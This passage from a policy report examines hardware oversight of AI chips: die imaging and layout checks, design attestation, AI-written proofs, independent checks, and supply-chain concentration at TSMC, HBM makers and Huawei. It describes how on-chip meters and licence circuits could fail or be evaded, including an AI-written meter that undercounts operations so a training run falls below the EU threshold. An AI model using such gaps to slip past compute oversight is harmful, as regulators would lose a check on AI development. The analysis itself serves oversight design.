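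A complete proof can establish that the elliptic-curve circuit does its calculation correctly, but not that the cryptography is secure. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced could therefore make even a correct circuit obsolete. Caliptra's developers had already prepared for this kind of problem. Version 2.0 added a post-quantum signature scheme, according to a presentation by CHIPS Alliance (2025).

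### Comparing a chip with its layout

Everything so far concerns design files. To check whether the fab followed the layout, a laboratory can remove the chip's layers and photograph them with an electron microscope.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether they could check four chips from different generations against their design files. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so one team made ten small changes to each design file. The other team looked for the differences without knowing where they were.

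| Chip generation | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 10 of 10 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nanometres | 10 of 10 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nanometres | 10 of 10 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nanometres | 7 of 10 | 360 | About 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all on the most advanced chip. Puschner said the results "give cause for cautious optimism", according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

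The 517 false alarms are few for chips with 3.4 million cells in total, and one person could check them in about nine hours at a minute each. But the false-alarm rate on the 28-nanometre chip was about one in 4,000 cells. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce around 245,000 false alarms, which would be two years' work for one person.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images with a better method that found every planted change and reduced false alarms on three of the four chips. They concluded that images of this kind still can't rule out every change. So some of the 2023 failures came from the analysis, and other laboratories could correct them without buying a new microscope.

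AI chips are much more advanced than any of these four, and the H100 belongs to a 5-nanometre generation. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reconstructing circuits from chips and other hardware. Of the papers that report photographing chips and name the generation, most cover chips between 180 and 28 nanometres, and only four cover chips at 22 nanometres or below. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that researchers can't yet properly verify chips from current generations. They could reproduce key results from only seven of the papers they reviewed, mostly because few researchers had released working code or data.

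Industry is ahead of universities in at least one step. DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025), in *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, describe how to remove the layers of an entire 10-nanometre chip evenly enough to photograph them. They work for the equipment company Varioscale and the defence contractor L3Harris. Intelligence agencies may be able to do more than anyone has published, but a treaty partner would have little reason to accept their findings without seeing the method.

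Size is another obstacle. The 28-nanometre images covered 0.962 square millimetres, and an H100 measures about 814. At the same speed, one microscope would need:

(814 / 0.962) × 36 hours ≈ 30,500 hours, or about three and a half years

That is for a single layer, without the finer detail needed for a newer chip. Photographing one square millimetre around a security circuit would be far more practical.

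X-ray imaging may eventually make it possible to check a chip without destroying it. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports three-dimensional images of a modern chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. However, the imaging used a particle accelerator, and the sample was less than 5 micrometres across. It would take about 40 million such samples to cover an H100. The institute has also imaged a chip made with a 16-nanometre process without cutting out a sample, but at a coarser resolution of 18.9 nanometres.

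### Hardware design attestation

Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout was free of backdoors, because they wanted to catch a dishonest fab. Dorschel and colleagues made the same assumption and explicitly excluded compromised design tools. Their results therefore don't address the main concern about AI designers. If an AI system made a mistake in a licence circuit and the fab copied it, the chip would still match the layout.

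Baker and colleagues consider the harder case in which inspectors don't trust the designer either. They call one missing capability hardware design attestation: given a scan of a chip's layout and the code that supposedly describes it, decide whether the two match. They list this as an open research problem. A full inspection would go roughly like this:

1. Inspectors choose chips at random from those in use.
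2. A laboratory removes the layers and scans each one.
3. Software compares the scans with the layout that the company has disclosed.
4. Software checks that this layout matches the netlist and the RTL code, and that nobody has added analog circuitry that the netlist leaves out.
5. Engineers look for mistakes and backdoors in the RTL code.

For the fourth step, inspectors could instead rerun the company's design software and check whether it produces the same layout. Baker and colleagues warn that the software may give a different result each time, and that designing a modern chip can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Rerunning the software for one small block would take much less computing power, but the results might still differ.

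The number of chips to inspect depends on what the inspectors fear. A design mistake is in every chip, so one would be enough. But suppose that a fab had altered only 1% of the chips. The chance that a random sample of 100 would contain none of the altered ones is:

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

Inspectors would need to destroy 299 chips to have a 95% chance of picking at least one that the fab had altered. At $30,000 each, that would cost about $9 million, not counting the laboratory work. They would also have to recognise the change.

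Baker and colleagues think inspectors could work much faster by using several microscopes to scan different layers of different copies of a chip at the same time, and by scanning only certain parts of it. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. If scanning each layer of a security circuit took 36 hours, one microscope would need 150 days to scan 100 layers, while 100 microscopes, each with its own copy of the chip, could finish in a day and a half.

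Besides checking the security circuit, inspectors have to confirm that the rest of the chip depends on it, because even a flawless root of trust is useless if it controls nothing. They also need to scan the memory that holds the first start-up code, since compromised firmware could give a false report about itself, much like the compiler in Thompson's argument.

Even a complete match would not show who controls the chip's keys. Designers are normally authorized to sign firmware updates, so Baker and colleagues say that a treaty would need a way to revoke the designers' keys. They also point out that a designer might understate a chip's speed, which would lead to underestimates of how much computing it does. Inspectors could compare the chip's performance with that of known chips, or study its circuits for a more exact figure.

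All this would require companies to disclose valuable designs. Baker and colleagues suggest that better security could partly compensate companies for this. They add that thieves have reportedly already stolen many leading chip designs, though that argument may do little to reassure companies.

Inspectors can check hardware more easily when they own it, because they can buy it from suppliers they trust, or run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers and compare the answers. This is a strong reason to put as much of the monitoring as possible in separate devices, especially since methods for inspecting an AI chip from an untrusted designer are still at the research stage.

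### AI as the verifier

AI could make many of these checks cheaper, but their reliability depends on whether the AI searches for flaws or writes proofs. A search can miss flaws, and even the best model in MacDonald and colleagues' experiment missed half of the known bugs.

A faulty proof is easier to catch than a missed bug. lowRISC says the free software it uses can produce a certificate that lets others verify each proof. If an AI system suggests a false invariant, the proof fails and the engineers lose some time, but the mistake doesn't get into the chip.

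AI is therefore a promising tool for finding invariants, which took Ploix and colleagues much manual work. Hickey's agents have already written proofs for part of a small processor. Baker and colleagues expect progress in AI to reduce the cost of formal verification and extend it to more complex designs.

Companies have begun to sell AI tools for security checks. In May 2026, Caspia Technologies (2026) announced new features for AI agents in its verification software and some results from its own security audit of Caliptra. A seller's announcement is weak evidence of how many flaws its product misses.

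AI can also help read images of chips. *SAMSEM* (Paar, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general method for identifying metal lines, a task that usually needs new settings for each manufacturing process. Karadağ and colleagues don't expect full automation soon, and report that image-recognition programs often do badly on chips unlike those in their training data. Inspectors would face this problem with every new generation of AI chips.

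A valid proof of the wrong statement can be hard to spot. Suppose an AI system proves that "whenever a licence lapses, the chip slows down within ten clock ticks". This is true of a circuit that works correctly, but it is also true of a faulty circuit in which licences never lapse, because that chip never has to slow down. Engineers can guard against this by requiring a second proof that a licence can lapse, but they have to think to ask for it.

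### Independent checks

A misreading of the specification can get past both the tests and the proofs if the same AI system wrote them and the RTL code, as happened with Redwood. Suppose a regulator wants a meter to count "arithmetic operations". AI chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in one step. This usually counts as two operations, but an AI system could reasonably count it as one. It would then write a meter that adds one for each step, tests that expect one, and a proof that the meter always adds one. The tests would pass, the coverage could reach 100%, and the proof would be valid, but the meter would report half the true figure. A training run of 1.8 × 10^25 operations would then appear to be below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

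Different kinds of independent check would catch different mistakes. A second equivalence checker would help if the synthesis software or the first checker had a bug, but not if the mistake were in the code itself, because the netlist would still match the code.

If the regulator's engineers wrote their own short model of the meter as a separate specification, formal verification would find a disagreement at the first multiplication and reveal the misunderstanding. A reviewer who knew the convention might also notice the mistake by reading the properties, especially properties written in plain language.

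A simple test on the finished chip would also catch this mistake. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes a billion multiply-and-add steps. Each step counts as two operations, so the total is two billion. An inspector who had calculated that total beforehand would see that the meter showed only one billion. Testing can't cover every input, but it is good at catching a mistake that affects all of them.

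The proof of Ibex benefited from this kind of independence. A working group oversees the RISC-V specification, other engineers designed the processor, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed the proof, and commercial and free tools have checked it. But both sets of tools start from nearly the same translation of the specification, made with the same program, so a mistake in the translation could affect both results.

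Open-source designs with different names can also share circuits. According to lowRISC's *Security IP*, many of OpenTitan's circuits are also part of Caliptra. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors that vote. This would offer less protection if one processor used OpenTitan, another used Caliptra, and both contained the same faulty cryptographic circuit. A buyer would have to compare the processors block by block to find out whether they shared circuits.

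Independent specifications would be useful even before anyone designed a chip. Two governments could independently write formal models of a meter from the text of a treaty, then use software to search for inputs on which the models give different results. If one model counted a multiply-and-add step as one operation and the other counted it as two, the negotiators could correct the treaty's text.

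## Evidence on who can design and make advanced chips

Even a perfectly verified meter is of little use to a regulator if most AI chips don't contain it. People who propose hardware-enabled mechanisms usually assume that a few companies supply nearly all advanced chips, so a rule binding those companies would cover most of the world's AI hardware. AI-assisted design could weaken this assumption by letting many more companies design chips, but so far it has not given them any new manufacturers to make those chips.

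### More designers and less time

A shortage of skilled labour has always limited who can design a chip. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese article written from an investor's point of view, reports that about 53% of semiconductor companies have trouble hiring engineers who know the leading design software. It also reports that AI is cutting design cycles from 18–24 months to less than a year. Start-ups such as Ricursive and Architect Labs hope to make custom chips practical for many more companies.

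If they succeed, regulators will have more designs to check and less time for each. For example, if 20 companies each finished a design every two years, there would be 10 designs a year. If AI doubled the number of companies and halved the cycle, there would be 40 designs a year. A six-week inspection would also be harder to fit in, because it would lengthen an 18-month project by about 8% and a nine-month project by about 15%.

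Much of this is still a prediction. Huxiu cites an estimate that writing and verifying RTL code takes 12 to 14 months of a two-year project. If AI eliminated that work, the project would still take 10 to 12 months, so a shorter cycle would require savings elsewhere too. The article's main example is Jalapeño, which OpenAI says took about nine months from initial design to tape-out.

Chip companies are trying AI agents widely but cautiously. ChipAgents, a start-up that sells them, says more than 120 semiconductor companies have its product. But in a typical trial of such a tool, fewer than ten engineers use it for 12 to 18 months before their company decides whether to expand its use. OpenAI was also careful in its June announcement, saying that AI could lower computing costs across the industry if it helps engineers design better chips faster.

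Custom chips are becoming more common. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) cites projections that servers containing them will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. Shipments of custom chips are projected to grow by 44.6%, compared with 16.1% for GPUs sold on the open market. But this is weak evidence that AI design tools caused the growth. Google was using large numbers of its own chips by 2022, before language models wrote much RTL code, and big cloud companies have good reason to want chips that suit their own work.

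Chip design is also still fairly concentrated. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's provided much of the rest. A regulator who could set binding rules for those three designers would therefore cover most of today's AI computing power.

### AI developers as chip designers

Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all design AI chips and develop AI models. According to Epoch AI, Google had more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Huxiu reports that Anthropic is hiring a team to develop chips for its Claude models, with jobs ranging from choosing the architecture to testing the first manufactured chips.

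If a law required meters in chips that AI developers design themselves, the developers would be building the devices meant to oversee them, whereas a developer that buys its chips from Nvidia would get a meter designed by another company. Google may also never sell or export a chip it designs for its own American data centres, so export conditions like those in the Chip Security Act would not apply to that chip. A regulator would need a domestic law that covers chips made for a company's own use.

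These developers still depend on other companies. OpenAI needed Broadcom to turn Jalapeño into silicon, and TSMC makes chips for all five companies. A law could therefore make a supplier that doesn't train models partly responsible for the meter, although the supplier would still want to please its customer.

### What a finished design still needs

The best reply to the argument about new designers is that a design can't compute anything until someone manufactures it. An AI chip usually combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, joins them through thousands of tiny connections.

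Counterpoint Research publishes market shares for foundries, the companies that make chips for others, and Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) does the same for memory. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reports TSMC's targets for packaging. With Huxiu's figure for design software, they give this picture:

| What a designer needs | Main suppliers | Recent figures |
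|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Over 90% of revenue together |
| Manufacture of the logic dies | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | 75%, 6% and 5% of foundry revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% of the market, second quarter of 2026 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Target of 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month |

Chip manufacturing has become more concentrated while AI design tools have spread. TSMC's share of foundry revenue has risen from 65% in the second quarter of 2024, when Samsung's was 10%, to 75% now. TSMC's share depends on how analysts define the market. Zeng expects it to be 44% in 2026 under a broader definition that includes companies that manufacture the chips they design.

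Both measures cover old kinds of chip as well as new ones, so they understate TSMC's lead in the kind that AI needs. TSMC earns 79% of its wafer revenue from 7-nanometre and more advanced processes, as 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. Applied to Counterpoint's 75%, that gives:

0.75 × 0.79 ≈ 0.59 of all foundry revenue

Even if everything that Samsung's foundry and SMIC made were equally advanced, TSMC's share of this class would be:

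0.59 / (0.59 + 0.06 + 0.05) ≈ 84%

This rough estimate leaves out Intel, which mainly makes chips of its own design. Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre products to market in early 2026, months before TSMC's were due, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC therefore has two serious rivals in the newest technology, though Counterpoint Research thinks Samsung must lower its defect rate on 2-nanometre chips before it can win many advanced orders.

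Older figures also suggested that production was concentrated. Ansari cites a 2023 count of fewer than two dozen facilities that could make chips below 14 nanometres, but manufacturers have expanded since then. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared the AI and nuclear supply chains. Many steps in making AI chips had only one to three companies, while export-controlled nuclear goods each had 6 to 59 manufacturers.

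New designers also have to compete for factory space, so AI may make chip designs plentiful long before advanced chips are. TechInsights describes a shortage of leading-edge capacity, which means a start-up with an excellent AI-written design could have to wait behind Nvidia and Apple.

But US regulators can't simply give orders to these suppliers. TSMC is Taiwanese, and SK Hynix and Samsung, which together have more than 80% of the HBM market, are South Korean. The United States would need cooperation from the governments of Taiwan and South Korea, or enough leverage to make the companies comply.

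### Tape-out as a checkpoint

Since every design has to go to a fab, tape-out is a natural point at which to require an oversight mechanism. Such a rule could work like this:

1. A regulator approves a standard oversight block, such as a licence circuit.
2. A company designing an AI chip above a certain speed includes the block, and sends its layout and netlist to an accredited laboratory.
3. The laboratory checks that the block is present and unaltered, and that the rest of the chip depends on it.
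4. The laboratory signs a digital fingerprint of the layout file.
5. The fab computes the fingerprint of the file it receives, and starts manufacturing only if the two match.

The fab would not have to judge the design, and the rule would apply equally to Nvidia and to a start-up whose AI agents had written everything. The third step would be the hardest because large chips are difficult to inspect. The laboratory also could not check firmware that the company wrote after tape-out.

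Ansari found 20 mechanisms in the literature from 2022 to 2026, and none is a design check at tape-out, although someone may have proposed one elsewhere. The closest are a register that tracks each chip from the factory onwards, and controls on chipmaking equipment and fabs. One version of these controls would copy the manufacturing standards that regulators apply to medicines.

Belfield suggests a treaty that would introduce similar measures in stages, starting with unique identities and a register for advanced chips, then random audits, and then features on the chips themselves. Only countries that accepted rules on AI development, with inspections to check compliance, could import the chips. If the countries that host the leading fabs joined, they could enforce the on-chip features at tape-out.

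The United States already requires Nvidia's H200 chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, to pass through an American testing laboratory before they go to China, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026). The rule exists so that the government can collect a 25% tariff, so the laboratory doesn't check for oversight circuits. But it shows that a government can add a checkpoint to this supply chain.

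A checkpoint at the fab also fails if the fab doesn't know who its customer really is. Epoch AI cites an examination that found logic dies made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910C, the company's leading AI chip in 2025. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of foreign silicon and memory despite American export controls.

Regulators would have to decide how fast a chip must be before the rule applies. A company could keep each chip just below that limit and use more of them, much as Huawei makes up for weaker chips by joining 384 of them into one system.

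Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that people in the supply chain see TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly. That power could help a regulator if TSMC made its customers accept an oversight block, but it could also let TSMC refuse to police them.

### China's own chips

An American rule enforced at TSMC would not cover chips made in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much larger. Huawei's chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s on paper, and Nvidia's to 23 million:

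880,000 / 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Chinese companies shipped about 1.65 million AI chips within China in 2025, or 41% of the market there, and Huawei accounted for roughly half of them, according to BTW Media. Cambricon, another Chinese supplier, is aiming for 500,000 in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. If the other Chinese companies together matched Huawei's computing power, the Chinese total would still be only about 8% of Nvidia's.

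Huawei's 2026 output, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, would leave a large gap in a treaty despite being a small share of the market. Leading developers train on clusters of more than 100,000 chips, and Huawei's output would equal more than eight clusters of 100,000 H100s. The number of clusters usable for training would be lower, since half of the chips are meant for running models and have slower memory, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Even so, China could probably train very large models entirely on chips that no American regulator had approved.

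Memory limits Huawei's production more than design does. SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that SMIC, China's main foundry, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. It also forecast that Huawei could make millions of logic dies a month from 20,000 of those wafers. But about a third of the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

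Chinese companies are expanding their own HBM production quickly. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's supply of usable HBM to be 11 times Huawei's domestic supply, down from 73 times in 2026. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives the overall gap:

11 × 9 = 99

With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. If it also used ten times that amount of smuggled HBM, the figure would rise to about 11%.

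Better design could do little to close such a gap. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. If AI made every Huawei circuit 10% smaller, as OpenAI reports for part of Jalapeño, Huawei could fit about 11% more circuits into the same space. It would need about 98% more to match that density, and Nvidia can also use AI to shrink its circuits. SMIC also takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei AI chip, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC, according to estimates that Tom's Hardware attributes to JP Morgan.

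Chinese production is also concentrated, so a treaty with Beijing could cover much of the country's output by binding Huawei and SMIC, but no such agreement exists. Selling China American chips with built-in oversight may not be an adequate substitute. Washington began to consider licences for H200 sales case by case in January 2026, but Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing was approving imports selectively. By May, Nvidia's chief executive was saying that the company had "dropped to zero" in China.

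### How long the concentration will last

Ansari argues that the concentration may end before the mechanisms are ready. Ansari estimates that the mechanisms will start to be widely used between late 2031 and 2034. Control over manufacturing stops being effective in about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and in about 2036 in the optimistic one.

The fastest schedule would therefore finish only months before the pessimistic date. The slowest would finish about two years after the pessimistic date and only about two years before the optimistic one. These calculations assume that leading chip companies started work in April 2026.

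Ansari gives three reasons why the period is ending: developers are learning to train models across distant data centres, better algorithms need less computing power, and more countries are learning to make advanced chips. Ansari does not list AI-assisted design as a reason. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. If that method worked for the largest models, meters and licences would have to cover many small sites, even if TSMC made every chip.

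Based on the 2026 figures, the pessimistic date looks too early for manufacturing. TSMC's share is still rising, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. It also doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, before then. But these forecasts stop at 2030, and even Ansari's fastest schedule would finish after that.

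Strict rules could hasten the end of this concentration. Tang and Tran warn that each extra layer of monitoring gives China another reason to rely on its own chips, which shortens how long American companies have influence there. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up innovation in the rival country. A location check might have little such effect, but a remote off-switch in every exported chip would give foreign governments a strong reason to pay for their own fabs.
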